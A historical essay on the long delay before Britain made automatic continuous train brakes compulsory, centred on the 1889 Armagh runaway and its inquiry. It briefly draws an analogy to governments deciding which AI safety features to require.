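# Why Britain made automatic train brakes compulsory only after the Armagh disaster of 1889, and what the delay suggests about required AI safety features

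## What is an automatic brake, and what happened at Armagh?

An automatic brake applies itself when the train breaks apart, or when the pipe or other connection that works the brake fails. Several makers offered such brakes to British railway companies by the late 1870s, and in 1877 the government told the companies that it regarded automatic action as essential. Parliament did not make automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains until August 1889, 79 days after a runaway excursion train near Armagh, in the north of Ireland, killed 80 people.

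The Board of Trade, the government department that investigated railway accidents, pressed for better brakes, but before 1889 it had little power to make companies change their equipment. The best-known opponent of automatic brakes was the London and North Western Railway. It carried about a tenth of all passenger traffic in the United Kingdom, the MP William Baxter told the Commons in June 1879, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. The usual explanation for the long delay is that this company objected to the cost, and other companies held back because they exchanged carriages with it. Whether that explanation is right also matters today, because governments are deciding which safety features to require in AI systems and which to leave to developers' judgement.

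Delays of this kind combine legislative lag, the time from official recognition that a device is necessary to a law requiring it, and compliance lag, the time from that law to the device's general use. The legislative lag depends heavily on the starting date. In September 1858, 31 years before the Act of 1889, the Board of Trade warned the companies by circular that most trains had too little brake power. The Board's circular of 30 August 1877, whose date appears in Hansard for June 1889, set out conditions for brakes, including automatic action, twelve years to the day before the Act. The shorter figure suits the automatic brake better, because the 1858 circular dealt with stopping power and not with what happens when carriages separate from a train. As an example of compliance lag, Hansard shows that the company whose train ran away at Armagh was still waiting in August 1890, fourteen months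 after the accident, for its formal order to fit better brakes.

### How the brakes worked

Early trains had only hand brakes. These were on the tender, the vehicle behind the engine that carries coal and water, and in each brake van, where a guard turned a handle to screw blocks against the wheels. The driver signalled for the brakes, and each guard applied his own when he noticed the signal. Most carriages had no brake. When a coupling parted, the detached portion could stop only if it included a brake van, the guard was at his handle, and that one van could hold the weight of everything coupled to it.

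A continuous brake lets one person apply brakes on every vehicle of a train from one place. The London and North Western Railway used Clark and Webb's chain brake, in which a chain ran under the carriages and pulled the brake blocks against the wheels when tightened. Chain brakes could not spread the force evenly along the train. They had a worse problem when a train parted, because the broken chain went slack and released the blocks.

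The simple vacuum brake replaced the chain with a pipe. John Smith of Pittsburgh invented the type used at Armagh, which O'Farrell (1982) describes in *A Study of Railway Accidents in Ireland*. Under each carriage hung a collapsible sac of rubber or leather, folded like a concertina and anchored at one end. To brake, the driver blew steam through a device on the engine called an ejector, which sucked the air out of the pipe and the sacs. Atmospheric pressure then squeezed the sacs shut, and their free ends pulled on rods that pressed the blocks to the wheels. To release the brake, the driver let air back in, and springs opened the sacs. The guard could not apply the brake. The system used steam only during braking, which made it cheap to run.

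When a train with this brake separated, the pipe separated too. Air rushed in through the open ends and filled the sacs, releasing any brake that was on. The driver could not reapply it, because his ejector could not create a vacuum in an open pipe. If someone plugged the end of the pipe on the front portion, the driver could use the brakes there again. The rear portion had no ejector, so it had no vacuum brake until an engine came back for it.

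The automatic vacuum brake uses the same steam ejector and the same kind of pipe but reverses the action. According to Railway Wonders of the World's *Stopping Trains by Atmospheric Pressure*, the change depended on one small part, a ball valve where the pipe joins the brake cylinder on each vehicle. Before the train starts, the ejector draws air out from below the piston in each cylinder, and also from above it, past the ball. With a vacuum on both sides, the piston stays put and the brake stays off. When air enters the pipe, it pushes up from below and forces the ball onto its seat, which keeps air out of the space above. With air beneath it and a vacuum above, the piston rises and applies the brake blocks. The driver or guard can let the air in on purpose, and a parted coupling also lets it in, which applies the brakes on both portions of the train at once.

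George Westinghouse's automatic brake gets the same result with compressed air. A pump on the engine fills the pipe and, through a valve on each vehicle, a small reservoir. When the pressure in the pipe falls, the valve opens a path from the reservoir to the brake cylinder, and the stored air presses the brake blocks against the wheels. If the train parts, the pipe empties and each carriage brakes using the air in its own reservoir.

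Both automatic types therefore keep the means of braking on every vehicle and use the connection with the engine only to hold the brake off. Engineers call such a device fail-safe because a failure leaves it in the safe condition. The simple vacuum brake and the chain brake are not fail-safe, because they need an intact connection just when it is most likely to have broken. Fail-safe brakes do have drawbacks. The automatic vacuum brake cost somewhat more to build, and its ejector used steam for the whole journey. A burst hose would also stop a train that was in no danger.

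### The accident of 12 June 1889

The runaway train belonged to the Great Northern Railway of Ireland. Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom, and the Board of Trade sent one of its inspectors, Major-General C. S. Hutchinson, to investigate. He took evidence from fifteen witnesses, including one in hospital and one in prison, and dated his report 8 July 1889. The account below relies mainly on that report, which is reproduced in full in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002).

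The company had agreed to take a Sunday school party of about 800 from Armagh to the seaside at Warrenpoint, and its staff at Dundalk planned a train of thirteen vehicles. About 940 people turned up with tickets, roughly two-thirds of them children by the station-master's estimate, and the train that left Armagh had fifteen vehicles. Thomas McGrath, the driver, had been a driver for two years and had never driven this line. He said he had protested at the extra carriages and the station-master had dismissed his protest. James Elliott, the chief clerk in charge of the excursion, arranged for the engine of the next train to push from behind. McGrath then told Elliott he could manage alone, and Elliott cancelled the help.

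The train left at 10.15 and began a climb of about three miles, first at 1 in 82 and then at 1 in 75. At 10.33 it stalled about 200 metres short of the top. The simplest option was to wait for the next train, which was due to leave Armagh at 10.35 and whose engine could have pushed the stalled train over the summit. Elliott decided instead to divide the train. The engine would take the front five vehicles to a siding at Hamilton's Bawn, about a mile and a half ahead, and come back for the other ten.

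Every vehicle had the simple vacuum brake. When William Moorhead, the guard at the front, pulled apart the pipe between the fifth and sixth vehicles, he released the vacuum brake on all fifteen. He then plugged the pipe, which gave McGrath back the brakes on the front five. Only one hand brake, in the last vehicle, and some stones now held the rear ten. Moorhead had put a stone behind one wheel of the sixth vehicle so he could slacken the coupling. Thomas Henry, the rear guard, had screwed down his hand brake and then, on Elliott's orders, climbed out to wedge more stones under the wheels at his end.

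For a short time both portions stood still. McGrath let his engine roll back, 12 to 18 inches by Moorhead's estimate, to get a start on the slope. This pushed the sixth vehicle over its stone. It and the eight carriages behind it ran back against the brake van, and the van's wheels crushed the stones beneath them and began to turn. Henry scrambled aboard, and he and two passengers tried to give the brake handle another turn. Moorhead ran after the carriages to recouple them and fell twice.

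The staff at Armagh had no way of knowing that the track ahead was blocked. They dispatched trains by time interval, which let one passenger train follow another after ten minutes, and the 10.35 had left a few minutes late. Its crew saw the runaway carriages coming out of a cutting about 500 yards away. Patrick Murphy, the driver, had slowed from about 25 miles an hour to about 5 when the carriages hit his train on top of a 46-foot embankment. The collision destroyed the last three vehicles of the excursion train. By the date of his report, Hutchinson had counted 78 dead, 22 of them aged fifteen or under, and 260 injured. The final death toll was 80.

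The carriages could not have been going faster than about 56 miles an hour when they crashed. They had rolled a mile and a half (2,414 metres) down a gradient of 1 in 75, a fall of 2,414 ÷ 75, or about 32 metres. If nothing had slowed them, all the energy of the fall would have gone into speed, and v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 32.2) gives 25 metres a second, or 56 miles an hour. This limit is the same whatever the train's weight. McGrath, following with the front portion, thought the carriages did not pass 30 miles an hour until near the end, while Hutchinson estimated 40. Energy rises with the square of speed, so at 40 they would have had about half the energy of the fall. Friction, air resistance and whatever grip the hand brake had must have taken the rest.

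The second train nearly ran away too. It also had the simple vacuum brake, which stopped working when the collision tore the engine from its tender and broke the train in two. Both pieces rolled back towards Armagh for about a quarter of a mile, until Murphy stopped one with the tender's hand brake and the guard stopped the other from his van.

### Hutchinson's findings

Hutchinson wrote that an automatic continuous brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. Disconnecting the brake pipe would have applied the brake, or kept it on, throughout the rear portion of the train, and the nudge from the engine would not have moved those vehicles. The brake worked on four wheels of each vehicle, so forty braked wheels would have held the ten vehicles instead of four.

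He also found that the four should have been enough. On 22 June he took the same engine up the same hill with twelve of the original vehicles, three others like those destroyed, and nearly 40 tons of weight in place of the passengers. He had the train divided at the same point. With one hand brake screwed down and no stones under the van, the rear ten vehicles stayed still when the front portion bumped them. The weights listed in the appendix to his report make this plausible. The ten loaded vehicles weighed about 125 tonnes, and on a slope of 1 in 75 gravity pulls a train downhill with one seventy-fifth of its weight, here about 1.7 tonnes. The braked wheels of the van carried perhaps 7 tonnes, so they needed a grip of just under a quarter of that load, which a dry rail can supply with little to spare.

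Why the brake failed to hold remains uncertain. Two carriage examiners had seen it working that morning. Hutchinson thought that either Henry had not screwed it fully down or one of the passengers crowded into the brake compartment had turned the handle the wrong way after Henry got out. He gave Henry the benefit of the doubt and put most of the blame on Elliott, who had called the guard away from his brake without testing that it would hold. The company's rules forbade a guard to leave his van on a slope until he was sure the brake would hold, and they required someone to go back at once to stop any following train.

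Hutchinson also faulted McGrath for over-confidence and the foreman at Dundalk for sending an inexperienced driver with an engine that had little power in reserve. In the trial run, an experienced driver took the same engine up the hill at a steady 15 miles an hour. The station-master was criticized for letting staff lock the carriage doors on both sides, which very probably kept some passengers from jumping clear while the carriages were still moving slowly. Hutchinson added that the block system, under which a train may not enter a stretch of line until the one before it has left, would have kept the second train at Armagh and made the collision much less severe.

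These people's mistakes set the carriages rolling, but an automatic brake would have made those mistakes harmless because it needed nobody to apply it. The case for the brake therefore does not depend on excusing them. There is some reason to read Hutchinson's sentence about it with care, because he had recommended such brakes before and knew that legislation might depend on his answer. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the President of the Board of Trade, had told the Commons on 18 June, according to Hansard, that he would consider acting that session if the report supported the case for automatic brakes. But the finding follows from the way the two brakes work, and it would stand without Hutchinson's authority.

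The courts punished no one. An inquest jury found culpable negligence against six of the company's staff, and three of them were to face trial for manslaughter. The jury at Elliott's trial in Dublin in August could not agree, a second jury acquitted him in October, and the prosecutors then dropped the remaining cases. Meanwhile, MPs had complained that the company overworked its staff. One alleged that both guards were untried and that Moorhead had worked sixteen hours the day before. Moorhead testified that he had worked twelve, and Hutchinson considered both guards experienced, though neither was a regular guard. The general complaint of overwork was better supported. An official count in Hansard lists 693 occasions in a single month of 1888 when the company's 208 drivers and firemen had worked fourteen hours or more.

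### The warning of 1878

The Great Northern Railway of Ireland had known about the weakness of its brake for eleven years. The Board of Trade sent its circular of August 1877 to both Irish and British companies, and by the following March only one Irish company, the Midland Great Western, had replied, according to Hansard. Later in 1878 or thereabouts, a Great Northern train split in two and the portions collided. Hutchinson investigated that accident too and told the company that an automatic brake would have absolutely prevented it. The company's secretary answered that the simple vacuum brake was only on trial and that the company had not yet decided which brake to adopt.

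Francis Channing, a Liberal MP, put this history to Hicks Beach in the Commons on 11 July 1889 and asked whether the same brake had stayed in use ever since, including on the train at Armagh. Hicks Beach confirmed that the facts were as stated. The secretary's answer had been fair in 1878, when many companies were still comparing rival brakes, but it could not justify the company's position in 1889. The company had still not adopted an automatic brake, and it owned no engine or carriage that met the Board's requirements.

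Trains without automatic brakes were common in Ireland. Of the four principal Irish lines, only the Great Southern and Western had any automatic brakes, on one engine and six vehicles. In England, according to figures that Channing gave in June and Hicks Beach accepted, 18 per cent of the rolling stock still had no continuous brake and another 22 per cent had brakes that fell short of the Board of Trade's conditions. Hicks Beach told the Commons on 15 July that the Board advised every company to use an older safeguard, a brake vehicle with a guard in it at the tail of each train, but had no power to enforce the advice.

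## Why did the government rely on persuasion for three decades?

Until the early 1880s ministers chose to rely on persuasion. They believed that publicity had already improved railway signalling and that a law on brakes would do more harm than good. By 1883 the Board of Trade wanted a law, but bills failed in 1882, 1883 and 1884. The government dropped the last of them six days before an accident that killed 24 people.

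### The Royal Commission and the Newark trials

In its 1858 circular, the Board asked that a driver warned of a blocked line be able to stop a fast train before reaching the obstruction. Nobody had measured how far ordinary trains fell short of this. The Royal Commission on Railway Accidents, appointed in 1874, asked drivers and guards for their stopping distances, and they answered with guesses. T. E. Harrison, an engineer on the commission, described this in a letter that an MP read to the Commons in June 1879, according to Hansard.

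The commission therefore held trials near Newark, in the English Midlands, in 1875. Charles Francis Adams (1879), an American railway regulator, described them in *The Battle of the Brakes*. Two engineers, helped by soldiers of the Royal Engineers, compared eight brakes in about seventy runs over six consecutive working days. Each brake was fitted to a specially prepared train of a locomotive and thirteen carriages. The eight were Westinghouse's automatic brake, two American vacuum brakes and five English designs, which included steam, hydraulic and air brakes.

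The engineers began with trains that had only hand brakes, which took 1,120 yards to stop from an average speed of 47 miles an hour. Harrison wrote that railway officials had not expected so poor a result and admitted at once that trains needed much more brake power. The Westinghouse automatic brake performed best, and the commission used its results to set a standard that a train travelling at 50 miles an hour on level track should be able to stop within 275 yards.

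The improvement is clearer as a rate of slowing. A train that slows at a steady rate *a* from a speed *v* stops in a distance d = v²/2a. The standard required a train to stop from 50 miles an hour (22.4 metres a second) within 275 yards (251 metres), which means slowing at 22.4² ÷ (2 × 251), or about 1.0 metre per second squared. The trains with hand brakes slowed at about 0.22. Because stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, the commission allowed 400 yards at 60 miles an hour but only 100 yards at 30.

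In 1877 the commission recommended a law requiring every train to have enough brake power to stop within 500 yards in all circumstances, with penalties for companies that failed to comply. It set the limit loosely to allow for bad weather, slippery rails and gradients. The government therefore had an official recommendation to legislate on brakes twelve years before Armagh. But a powerful brake could meet the stopping distance without being automatic, so such a law might have left the simple vacuum brake in use on the Armagh train.

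### The conditions of 1877 and the returns

While the commission was sitting, the Board also wrote to the companies' association, sending two circulars in 1876 and a letter in January 1877, according to Hansard. The association's chairman replied in April that it did not seem essential for all companies to adopt one form of brake. In August the Board complained that the companies had not tried to agree on what a good brake should do, and it set out its own conditions, which Adams reproduced.

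The Board wanted a brake that stopped trains efficiently, acted instantly and was easy for drivers or guards to apply. In an accident, it had to apply itself instantly. Crews had to use it in daily working and be able to put it on and take it off easily on the engine and every vehicle. Its materials had to be durable and easy to maintain. The Board added that companies that seemed not to be trying would bring on government interference that neither side wanted.

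In 1878 Parliament passed an Act that did not require companies to fit continuous brakes, but did require them to report every six months how many engines and carriages they had fitted with them, and what kind they had used.

In June 1879 William Baxter used official figures to argue in the Commons for compulsion. He said the Board had investigated 1,234 accidents from 1870 to 1876, and that efficient brakes might have prevented 952 of them (77 per cent) or made them less severe. This is weak evidence for automatic brakes in particular, because it concerns efficient brakes in general, and it rests on inspectors' judgements after the event. A director of the London and North Western thought Baxter blamed brakes for too many accidents. The government still accepted Baxter's point. The Board had put the share at three quarters in its own circular, and its President, Viscount Sandon, told the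 House that this was "a great fact" that nobody could get over.

The returns also made it possible to estimate how long voluntary fitting would take. By Adams's figures, companies added continuous brakes to about 1,200 carriages in the second half of 1878 and had some 30,000 still to fit. At that pace, the work would have taken another twelve and a half years, until the middle of 1891. But 530 of the 1,200 carriages had received Smith's simple vacuum brake, which did not meet the Board's conditions. At the pace of the other 670, the work would have taken about 22 years.

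Fitting then sped up. According to Hansard, the number of carriages with some kind of continuous brake rose from a little over 8,000 at the end of 1878 to 17,654 at the end of 1880, or about 2,400 each half-year. Most of the new brakes were types that the Board regarded as inadequate. In December 1880 only about 11 per cent of carriages, or roughly 4,700, met its conditions, up from 2,300 a year earlier. At that rate, about 1,200 carriages per half-year, the remaining 38,000 or so would have taken another sixteen years. Companies later beat that rate, and about 60 per cent of English rolling stock complied by 1889. Persuasion worked slowly, and a company that had spent money on a non-automatic brake had a new reason to resist an automatic one.

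### Sandon's case against compulsion

Sandon answered Baxter with the fullest defence of persuasion that any minister gave. He said companies needed outside pressure to improve safety, because managers disliked asking directors for large sums and directors disliked telling shareholders that dividends would fall. He and Baxter disagreed about whether that pressure should come from publicity or from law.

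His main evidence came from signalling. Parliament had required companies to report each year on the block system and on interlocking, which stops a signalman from setting conflicting points and signals. Ten of the principal companies had interlocked 27–40 per cent of their points in 1870 and 44–56 per cent by the end of 1878. Their use of the absolute block system rose from 16–77 per cent in 1873 to 67–94 per cent in 1878.

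The block figures are impressive, but the interlocking figures are less so, since after eight years the best of the ten companies had interlocked little more than half its points. Sandon also could not separate the effect of the returns from that of accidents or the fear of a law. According to Hansard, the Earl of Aberdeen told the Lords in 1882 that a select committee had advised Parliament against a bill to make the block system compulsory, and that the leading railways had gone on to adopt the system anyway. This is good evidence that persuasion could work for signals. It applies less well to brakes, because a company could install signals on its own line without anyone's agreement, while its carriages often ran in trains with those of other companies.

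Sandon also feared that a law would lock the railways into one design. He said the best continuous brake of 1879 would probably be antiquated by 1890. Another speaker, a railway director and MP named Tennant, cited an Act of 1868 that required trains to carry a Board-approved means of communication between passengers, guards and drivers. The Board approved one device and the companies fitted it. The Board then withdrew its approval, and by Tennant's account the Act became a dead letter. The problem remained in July 1888, when Hansard records an MP telling the Commons that an inquest jury had asked for a communication cord on every passenger train after an accident killed four people at Hyde Junction.

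The precedent is a strong argument against a law that depends on an approved device, but a much weaker one against Baxter's proposal to enforce the Board's 1877 conditions. The Board had described what a brake must do without naming a make, so a company could have changed to a better brake at any time.

Sandon opposed writing even conditions into law, and his view had some merit. The Board could amend a circular whenever it liked, as Aberdeen pointed out, but only Parliament could amend an Act. Tennant also objected to the wording. He said no brake could be "instantaneously self-acting" in every accident, because an axle might break and leave the brake mechanism untouched. Better drafting could have dealt with that, for example by listing the failures that had to trigger the brake.

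The conditions may have left companies little choice of brake. Adams thought that they pointed to the Westinghouse brake and that at most one other met them all. Colonel Makins, an MP and railway director, said that four or five brakes were claimed to comply and that some undoubtedly did. If Adams was right, a law in 1879 would have given Westinghouse a near-monopoly, and Makins predicted that patent holders would double their prices once companies had to buy. The danger shrank as the automatic vacuum brake came into use. According to Hansard, the Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway had it by November 1882 on a train that partly derailed near Southport, and it stopped the vehicles still on the rails within seventy yards.

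Sandon also objected that a legal minimum soon becomes the most that anyone provides. If the law required trains to stop within 500 yards, he said, companies would never look for a brake that could stop one within 100. This is a reasonable worry about stopping distance, though his example was unrealistic. Stopping from 50 miles an hour in 100 yards takes a braking force of more than a quarter of the train's weight, which is more than the rails can reliably supply. The worry is hardly relevant to automatic action, because a brake either applies itself when a train separates or it does not. And in 1879 most companies were well below the proposed minimum, so just meeting it would have made their trains much safer.

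He also argued that companies would feel less responsible for safety if Parliament told them what to do. Several MPs agreed, including some who favoured pressure on the companies. Alexander Macdonald, who spoke for railway workers, warned that if the Board chose a particular brake, a company would excuse any accident by saying it had done what the Board wanted. He wanted the Board to set conditions and let the companies choose the brake, which would have weakened that excuse considerably.

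In 1877 the Board had already tried a threat, warning the London and North Western that a "heavy personal responsibility" would fall on those answerable if an efficient brake could have prevented an accident. The company went on fitting its chain brake and had it on 2,052 carriages by June 1879, according to Adams. The Board could not punish anyone for this, so its warning depended on directors fearing blame after an accident, and at Armagh the blame fell on railway staff.

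Finally, Sandon predicted that enforcing such a law would require "an increasing army of Government Inspectors". The Board would have needed some way to check compliance, but it already employed inspectors to investigate accidents, and companies were reporting on their brakes twice a year, so the extra work looks modest.

One MP, Bentinck, replied that Sandon was content to wait for accidents and then rely on shame, which he compared to shutting the stable door after the horse had gone. He added that the argument about frozen designs would rule out almost any railway law. The Commons never voted on Baxter's proposal, because the rules of the House prevented him from moving it that night. Sandon said he would wait to see how the Act of 1878 worked. That was reasonable when the Act was a year old, but it became harder to defend with each set of returns.

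Waiting also had a drawback that Sandon did not discuss. Baxter had heard, "rightly or wrongly", that companies expected legislation and had stopped fitting brakes until they knew what it would require. Makins asked the Board to say more clearly which brake it preferred, but the Board would not, because it did not want to be answerable for the choice. Companies had repeated warnings that a law might come, but no date and no assurance about which brakes would satisfy it.

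### The bills of 1882, 1883 and 1884

The Liberals took office in 1880 and at first changed little. In May their spokesman in the Lords promised another circular and said legislation might follow if the companies could not agree. Joseph Chamberlain, the new President of the Board of Trade, told a deputation that if companies defied public opinion he would have to ask Parliament for more powers. In July 1881 Lord Sudeley, speaking for the Board of Trade, said the Board would take no further steps for the moment because the London and North Western and other companies were discussing a standard coupling for their brake pipes.

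Earl De La Warr, who had raised the subject in the Lords for several years, then introduced a bill. According to Hansard, the bill he presented in February 1882 would have required every company to use brakes that met the Board's conditions on its passenger trains after 1 February 1885. It did not specify a particular brake, and it would have allowed the Board to make exceptions and inspect rolling stock. It would also have made a company liable for any vehicle on its line without a proper brake, even if another company owned it.

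The Lords gave the bill a second reading in March without a vote against it. Lord Colville of Culross, chairman of the Great Northern Railway in England, agreed that continuous brakes should be compulsory but asked De La Warr to remove the requirement for automatic action. He said that engineers disagreed about automatic action and that some saw it as a new danger. Aberdeen had once watched an automatic brake stop an express on a steep gradient against the driver's will. De La Warr admitted that such brakes sometimes "crept on" when nobody wanted them. The government asked him to delay the next stage until May so that its talks with the companies could continue.

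The bill came up for committee on 22 May, according to Hansard's *Railways (Continuous Brakes) Bill*. The Lords rejected it there on Colville's motion, as De La Warr recalled a year later. Colville had a commercial interest in the result as well as an engineering argument. He had told the Lords in 1881 that 90 per cent of his company's carriages had continuous brakes, but at the end of 1882 only two of its engines and fourteen of its carriages met the Board's conditions, according to Hansard. The bill would have made the company convert or replace nearly all its brakes within three years. Colville's doubts about safety may still have been sincere, but his motion shows that opposition to automatic brakes extended well beyond the London and North Western, and that a company could be quick to fit continuous brakes and still oppose the law.

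In June 1883 De La Warr asked what the government meant to do. He said that only six of about 79 companies had complied with the conditions to any great extent. Sudeley replied that experience since 1877 had confirmed the Board's view of the conditions. He said the government had no time to legislate that session, but the Board would gladly support a bill if De La Warr introduced one. De La Warr did so on 3 July. Ten days later, according to Hansard, Sudeley told him that it was too late in the session for his bill to pass and that the Board would bring in its own measure the following year. De La Warr withdrew the bill on that understanding.

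The old objections came up again in the debate on this second bill. Viscount Bury said an experienced railwayman had told him that no existing brake met all the conditions. De La Warr answered that the Westinghouse brake did, and Bury replied that some companies had reported that it failed. The Duke of Richmond and Gordon thought the whole principle was wrong, because responsibility for brakes belonged to the companies. The government had encouraged De La Warr to introduce the bill but then asked him to wait, and that request, rather than either man's objections, defeated it.

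Chamberlain introduced the government's bill on 22 May 1884. According to Hansard, its tenth section would let the Board order a company to provide continuous brakes "of some pattern approved by the Board" within a limited time. This was weaker than De La Warr's scheme in one respect, since no company would have to fit the brakes until the Board chose to order it. Requiring an approved pattern also brought back the weakness of the 1868 Act.

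Brakes were a small part of a bill mainly about what railways could charge for carrying goods. The Spectator of 31 May complained that traders had expected too much from the bill and might wreck a measure designed to survive the railways' opposition. According to Hansard, Chamberlain told the Commons on 26 June that a seriously opposed bill had little chance of passing so late in the session. The objections he heard that day concerned charges and appeals.

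The government then dropped the bill because of a larger dispute. The Lords had held up the Franchise Bill, which would have given the vote to many more working men outside the towns, and the Prime Minister, William Gladstone, decided to recall Parliament in the autumn to pass it. He told the Commons on 10 July that the government would drop nine other important bills to make room, and Hansard lists the Railway Regulation Bill among them. The Commons had never debated it. The traders would have had no reason to oppose a short bill containing only the clause on brakes, though it would still have had to compete for time.

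### Bullhouse

On 16 July 1884 an express from Manchester to London was running downhill near Penistone, in Yorkshire, when an engine axle broke. According to a contemporary report reproduced in Grace's Guide's *Penistone Railway Accident*, the engine, the tender and a horse-box behind them stayed on the rails. The coupling behind the horse-box parted, and the carriages left the track near Bullhouse Colliery. Some ran down an embankment and others fell over a bridge onto the road below. The accident killed 24 people and injured 62.

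The train belonged to the Manchester, Sheffield and Lincolnshire Railway and had the simple vacuum brake, so the carriages lost their brakes when they separated from the engine. Major Marindin, the Board's inspector, wrote that the value of automatic action in such a case "can hardly be contested". He reminded the company that this was its second emphatic warning in six months. In February a carriage had derailed near Dinting and cut the brake pipe. The train had dragged it towards a viaduct 100 feet high, more than 350 yards further than it would have gone with the brakes on. According to Hansard, the company's latest return still showed a non-automatic vacuum brake in September 1886, when part of another of its expresses broke away and ran down an incline at Penistone.

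The parliamentary timetable explains why no law followed at once. Gladstone had just cleared the government's programme, and he had promised the autumn sitting to the Franchise Bill and most of the next session to redrawing constituencies. According to Hansard, when De La Warr asked again in May 1885, Sudeley answered that the Board could not promote any railway legislation that session. The timetable explains less of the later delay, because Parliament considered railway bills again in 1886, yet no requirement for automatic brakes became law before Armagh.

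The cause of the accident probably mattered too. At Bullhouse a broken axle started the disaster, and an automatic brake could only have slowed the carriages after they broke loose. Nobody could say how many of the 24 people who died it would have saved. At Armagh an automatic brake would have kept the carriages from moving. The number of deaths is a less certain explanation, because the derailment at Shipton-on-Cherwell in December 1874 killed 34 people and led to the Newark trials but no law on brakes.

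In 1879 Adams predicted that unless companies gave up non-automatic brakes first, "some not-to-be forgotten catastrophe of the first magnitude", clearly traceable to such brakes, would end their use. He reasoned that a brake which works 99 times in 100 is dangerous because people come to trust it. In a thousand uses it would fail ten times. Luck would prevent harm in nine of those failures, and the tenth would cause a disaster. The numbers were only an illustration, but he could point to three American accidents in which a non-automatic brake had failed.

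Adams plainly favoured the Westinghouse brake, and he was wrong about the timing. He took a government statement in March 1879 to mean that Parliament would act soon and that the dispute was nearly over, but it lasted another ten years. His condition that the disaster must be traceable to the brake proved more accurate, since Bullhouse met it only in part and Armagh met it in full.

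## Did the London and North Western refuse the automatic brake because of its cost?

Cost was probably one reason the London and North Western refused automatic brakes, but there is no direct evidence that it was the main one. The refusal is usually blamed on Richard Moon, the company's chairman from 1861 to 1891, who had a reputation for economy. In public, Moon and his fellow directors said that automatic brakes were unsafe. They had also invested heavily in the chain brake, which the company's chief locomotive engineer had helped to design. By the time of the Armagh accident, the company was already fitting the automatic vacuum brake.

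### The evidence for the cost explanation

The cost explanation rests mainly on Moon's character. J. M. Dunn made it in a 1961 magazine article that Steamindex's *Francis [Frank] William Webb* reproduces. Webb, who took charge of the company's locomotives in 1871, changed its standard brake twice, from the chain brake to the simple vacuum brake and then to the automatic vacuum brake, and critics blamed him for the expense. Dunn thought it "more than likely" that Moon shared the blame, because Moon had discouraged spending on new devices until circumstances forced him to adopt them.

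Dunn had good reason to call both men thrifty. Moon kept trains down to 40 miles an hour to save fuel and wear, and Webb's tenders were probably among the lightest and cheapest in the country. But Dunn's claim about brakes is an inference, which Dunn called only "more than likely".

According to Steamindex's summary of his 2002 articles, Michael Rutherford described Moon as stingy about brakes but willing to see the value of signalling, which reduced accidents and let more trains use a line. This version of the explanation is more convincing, because better signals could bring in revenue every day, while a brake's automatic action was useful only when something went wrong. But in Steamindex's summaries, neither historian quotes a letter or minute in which Moon rejected an automatic brake because of its price.

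### What the directors said in 1879

Moon gave his reasons to the company's shareholders shortly before the Commons debate of June 1879, and William Baxter read some of his words to the House, according to Hansard. Moon had said that the directors "set their faces against self-acting brakes" and that he did not believe any man in his senses would risk the company's trains with one. In the lines Baxter quoted, Moon spoke only of danger, although shareholders would have been glad to hear that the directors were saving them money.

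Three MPs then defended the company. John Hick, a director with long experience of machinery, said that Moon must have meant only the automatic brakes then on offer. Hick said that he himself distrusted all automatic machinery, because a hidden flaw in the material could make it fail, and that he preferred a machine that needed the watchful eye of a careful man. He said the company had already spent about £100,000 on brakes and that cost was "not an element in their consideration". He added that if the directors knew of a better brake, they would adopt it at any cost.

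Knowles, who also spoke for the company, thought the block system was much more important than continuous brakes. He had heard good engineers say that passengers would be safer without such brakes if railways applied the block system properly and men did their duty. But he also complained that a company with 2,000 engines and 5,000 carriages could hardly fit whatever brake "any crotchety person" might invent. This complaint about scale comes close to an objection to cost.

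The directors had an obvious motive to deny in Parliament that they put money before lives, so Hick's denial is weak evidence by itself. Their arguments also conflicted. Lord Richard Grosvenor, the company's third defender, expected an improved chain brake to meet all the Board of Trade's conditions, including automatic action, which Hick had just said he distrusted on principle.

Webb did not treat automatic action as absurd either. According to Steamindex's list of his patents, he applied in January 1877 for a patent on a way to trigger automatic brakes when a train passed a signal at danger. In February 1878 he applied for another, on a brake that drew on a reserve of pressure or vacuum when the main supply stopped acting. The Westinghouse brake and the automatic vacuum brake both worked on this principle. An engineer may patent an idea long before he trusts it, but Moon's remark about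 men in their senses does not fit well with these applications.

Arthur Peel, a former Board of Trade minister, illustrated the weakness of the argument about signalling with an accident on the company's own line in 1877. A train was travelling at 40 miles an hour towards a place where 30 yards of track had been taken up. The driver had 1,500 yards' warning, but the train ran into the gap at six miles an hour. Some of its tyres were hot, some lukewarm and some cold, from which Peel concluded that four men had applied the brakes at four different times.

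The train slowed from 17.9 to 2.7 metres a second over 1,372 metres, an average deceleration of (17.9² − 2.7²) ÷ (2 × 1,372), or about 0.11 metres per second squared. The Royal Commission's standard was about nine times that. The driver had the warning that a signal could have given him, but the brakes were too weak to stop the train within that distance.

### Webb and the chain brake

John Clark invented the chain brake in 1862, before Webb took charge, and the company later took out a licence to use it. Webb altered the mechanism so that two blocks pressed on each wheel, one in front and one behind. Dunn dated this change to 1870, when Webb was managing a steelworks in Bolton. Grosvenor said Webb had made it as the company's second-in-command, a position he left in 1866. In either case, Webb's predecessor, John Ramsbottom, was still in charge, and Rutherford traced the policy of using the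 chain brake to him.

The brake fell short of the Board's conditions in more than one way. According to Hansard for March 1878, the company kept it for emergencies, and the crew could apply it along the whole train only with a communication cord. Adams recorded in *The Battle of the Brakes* that the Board told the company its brakes could not "in any reasonable sense of the word be called continuous". According to Hansard for July 1879, a government spokesman told the Lords that, judging by the company's own return, the brake was neither continuous throughout the train nor automatic.

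By then the company had the chain brake on 2,052 carriages, about two-fifths of the 5,000 that Knowles mentioned. By Baxter's count, it had fitted 600 of these brakes since the Board began sending circulars. Hick's £100,000 comes to about £49 a carriage, though the equipment itself must have cost less because some of the money went on experiments. Speakers in the debate priced an automatic brake at £27 to £35 a carriage, so the chain brake was not clearly cheaper. According to Hansard, De La Warr complained in May 1880 that the London and North Western and two other companies were fitting expensive brakes that were not automatic.

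The price of automatic brakes therefore does not explain very well why the company kept adding chain brakes. The money it had already spent on chain brakes explains it better. If the directors had adopted another brake, after defending the chain brake to the Board of Trade for years, they would have had to tell shareholders that most of £100,000 had gone on equipment they were about to remove.

Adams suspected a more personal motive. He called Webb the "part inventor and proprietor" of the brake, and he thought railway companies in general were choosing brakes in which their own officers had an interest. Grosvenor answered this kind of suspicion in the Commons by saying that the company had adopted Clark's brake after very great consideration, and that no officer had originally invented it because Webb had only improved it. This was true, but Grosvenor did not say whether Webb earned anything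 from the brake.

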